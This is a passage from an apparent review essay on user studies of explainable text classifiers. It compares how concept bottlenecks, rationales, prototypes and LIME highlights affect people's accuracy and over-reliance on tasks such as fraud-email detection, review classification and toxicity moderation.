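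Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that users rated its phishing detector's explanations 4.7 out of 5, but the study had only 20 volunteers, all with a background in computer science. Like the ratings from SelfExplain's 14 judges, this score measures plausibility. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how well it helped them anticipate the model's output.

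People find it hard to predict a model's output even when the explanation is exact. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained a bag-of-words logistic regression that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 87.8% accuracy. Participants guessed the model's label for a review, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. In 20 training rounds, one group also saw words highlighted according to the model's weights. Nobody saw highlights in the ten test rounds, because the highlights might have revealed the label. In those rounds, participants who had trained with highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the others.

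The model is the same kind as the soup model, but it adds up contributions from every word of a hotel review instead of from two words. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study of house prices in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. This supports the case for sparsity and suggests that even eight features may be too many.

Participants learned something from the weights. In the test rounds, they lowered the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the other group, although both groups reversed its label about equally often. For a BERT classifier, LIME and integrated gradients didn't help, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, shown with a list of its strongest cue words, did. So a post-hoc explanation can be useful if people learn patterns from it that apply to new reviews.

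Some evidence suggests that prototypes help people predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, only LIME on tabular data and a prototype model clearly improved people's predictions, and the prototype model helped only when people had to predict how changing the input would affect the output. Xie and colleagues also found that Proto-lm's prototypes helped annotators reproduce the model's labels better than a random baseline did.

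Whether a rationale model's explanations help people depends on their length. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed 110 crowd workers parts of film reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment. When the model had selected 10% of the text, the workers were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random text of the same length. At 40%, the F1 scores were about 0.80 for the rationales and 0.70 for random text. A penalty that favours very short rationales can therefore make them no more helpful to readers than random text. However, the study included only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so it can't show whether a rationale helps people notice a wrong label.

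### A concept bottleneck for suspicious emails

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions directly. They asked 363 people to classify ten emails each as legitimate or fraudulent, using the subject line and text but not the sender's address. They chose the emails so that a bottleneck model classified eight of the ten correctly, and gave participants no feedback on their answers.

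The model has six concepts and a linear readout. Three concepts are evidence of fraud: a problem alert, time pressure and encouragement to open an attachment. The other three are evidence that an email is legitimate: an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply. Each participant worked under one of four conditions:

- **No help:** the email alone.
- **Label only:** the email and the model's label.
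- **Fixed concepts:** the label and six boxes showing which concepts the model had detected.
- **Interactive concepts:** the same display, but participants could click a box to change a concept and see whether the label changed.

Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the label only and 83% in both concept conditions. All three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but the concepts were not significantly better than the label alone.

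Participants who saw fixed concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. People can check a concept against the email, so they may distrust the label if they notice that a box wrongly indicates time pressure. But the model got only two emails in ten wrong, so the 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy.

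The gain is also uncertain. Its p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold. Participants with interactive concepts saw the same information but did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. Neither the 68% nor the 55% differed significantly from the result without help, so the experiment doesn't establish that the label alone misled people or that concepts helped them.

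Participants who could change the concepts classified 82% of emails correctly when they did so and 83% when they didn't, so intervening brought no gain in accuracy. They made about seven changes on average over the ten emails, and 36% made none. As intended, they were more likely to change a concept when the model's value disagreed with the dataset's annotation (22% of cases) than when it agreed (9%).

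Bogani and colleagues suggest that the concepts were too subjective. Two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present in the emails and agreed only 74% of the time. Another possible reason is that even perfect corrections would have improved the model's labels very little. In their supplementary results on 1,000 test emails, the model was 92.3% accurate with its own concept scores and about 93% accurate with the annotated ones.

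The concepts were also weak. The encoder detected only 7% of the test emails that encouraged the reader to open an attachment. The concept displayed as "update notification" came from annotations for "curiosity", so its name didn't quite match what the encoder had learned. A bottleneck with more accurate encoders and better concept names might help people more.

Bogani and colleagues also ran an experiment with images, where the concepts were clearer. They asked 342 people to distinguish two species of sparrow using features such as a striped chest. Accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the label, 82% with fixed concepts and 83% with interactive ones. Participants were right about 88% of the images on which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Correcting concepts could also help more than in the first experiment, because the model's accuracy rose from 81% with its own concept scores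 to 100% with the annotated ones.

The interactive group did significantly better than the label-only group only when the researchers left out the 35% who never changed a concept, which raised its accuracy to 86%. The people who remained had chosen to interact, so they may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no comparable difference in the email experiment. That makes attentiveness less likely to explain the whole effect, but it doesn't replace a comparison between randomly assigned groups. On birds that the model got wrong, fixed concepts were no better than the label alone, unlike in the email experiment, where they helped.

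### Highlighted words and over-reliance

Explanations can look helpful simply because they persuade people to agree with an accurate model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model's help raised their accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the model alone reached 87.0%, so they would have done better by accepting every label it gave.

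Bansal and colleagues therefore chose beer and book reviews on which a RoBERTa classifier was 84% accurate, about as good as people. Around 100 crowd workers in each condition judged the sentiment of 50 reviews. On the beer reviews, they were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the classifier's label and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the label. The highlights made no significant difference to accuracy on the book reviews either.

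The averages don't show how highlights changed people's use of the label. On the beer reviews, highlights improved people's accuracy slightly when the classifier was right and reduced it when the classifier was wrong. Accepting a model's wrong answers is called over-reliance. But on the book reviews, highlights raised people's accuracy by five points when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who learned to trust the classifier less. Unlike the participants in the email experiment, their workers found out after every answer whether it was right.

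They also tried highlights chosen by a person, which showed evidence for both labels when the classifier was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw these highlights found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence, but the workers who saw the highlights were not significantly more accurate.

LIME's highlights are post-hoc estimates, so a faithful explanation might have worked better. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* with a rationale model, whose predictor receives only the highlighted words. They took the model from *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), which adds a network much like the complement predictor so that the selector includes all the toxic content instead of just enough to justify the label.

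In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, 480 participants estimated what share of people would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model misjudged, and its accuracy on the final labels was only 37.5%. Participants were 54.4% accurate without help, 52.5% with the model's prediction and 52.4% with the prediction and its rationale. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%, and adding the rationale left it almost unchanged at 53.3%.

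In another condition, the highlights came from a separate bag-of-words model, so they didn't show what the rationale model had used. Accuracy was 51.8%, not significantly different from accuracy with the true rationales. Faithfulness evidently made little difference to these participants. But the model judged about half of the comments non-toxic, so many had few or no highlights of either kind, and the experiment may have missed a modest difference.

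Highlights did affect speed and the kind of mistakes people made. Adding highlights to the prediction cut the time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. But when people saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated toxicity in 35% of cases, up from 28%, and overestimated it in 13%, down from 18%. They may have paid too little attention to the unhighlighted words. A moderator who has to catch every abusive comment could therefore do worse with highlights.

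Explanations in full sentences have had more success with toxic posts. *BiasX* (2023), a study with more than 450 participants, found that statements of the prejudice a post implies helped people recognise subtly toxic posts. Some participants saw statements written by experts, and others saw ones generated by GPT-3.5. The study shows that the right information can improve moderation, but it doesn't test interpretability by design, because the statements need not reflect how a classifier computes its label.

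### Effect sizes and missing comparisons

The table compares the experiments that measured accuracy without help, with the model's label and with an explanation as well. All figures are percentages.

| Experiment | Explanation | Model alone | No help | Label | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | Six concepts | 80 | 76 | 81 | 83 |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | Six concepts | 80 | 73 | 79 | 82 (fixed), 83 (interactive) |
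| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | LIME highlights | 84 | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | Rationale | 38 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

When the model was at least as accurate as people, seeing its label improved their accuracy by five to seven points. Adding an explanation changed accuracy by between −1 and +4 points, and none of these changes was significant for the full groups. Small benefits could have gone undetected. Carton and colleagues planned their study to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, which is larger than any effect of an explanation in the table.

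The concept results look slightly better than those for highlighted words, but the tasks, models and participants all differ. Bansal and colleagues also showed the classifier's confidence alongside its label, which made it harder for explanations to improve on the condition without them. A direct comparison would randomly assign participants to see either concepts or highlighted words for the same emails and labels. It would also need more than two model mistakes per participant to measure over-reliance well.

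The concept experiments also used much shorter explanations than many text classifiers produce. Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six concepts to make it manageable for participants, while CB-LLM has 208 for film reviews. Dugan and colleagues' detector of AI-written text typically has about 100 active features per document. Showing only the largest contributions would shorten these lists, but people might miss the reason for a mistake.

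For sparse autoencoder features, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replaces human participants with a language model, Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B receives a text, another model's output and descriptions of the one to five most important features, and judges whether that other model is toxic. Such a simulation can compare displays without recruiting people, but it can't show whether a moderator would make better decisions with them. The prototype studies have human participants, but they measure how well people judge similarity or predict the model's output, not whether people make better decisions.

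In the experiments in the table, people also judge texts or photographs that don't concern them personally, with little at stake. A restaurant owner disputing the label on a review, or an author accused of submitting AI-written work, instead needs to find the step that went wrong and persuade someone to correct it. An exact explanation could be especially useful for this, but classification accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.
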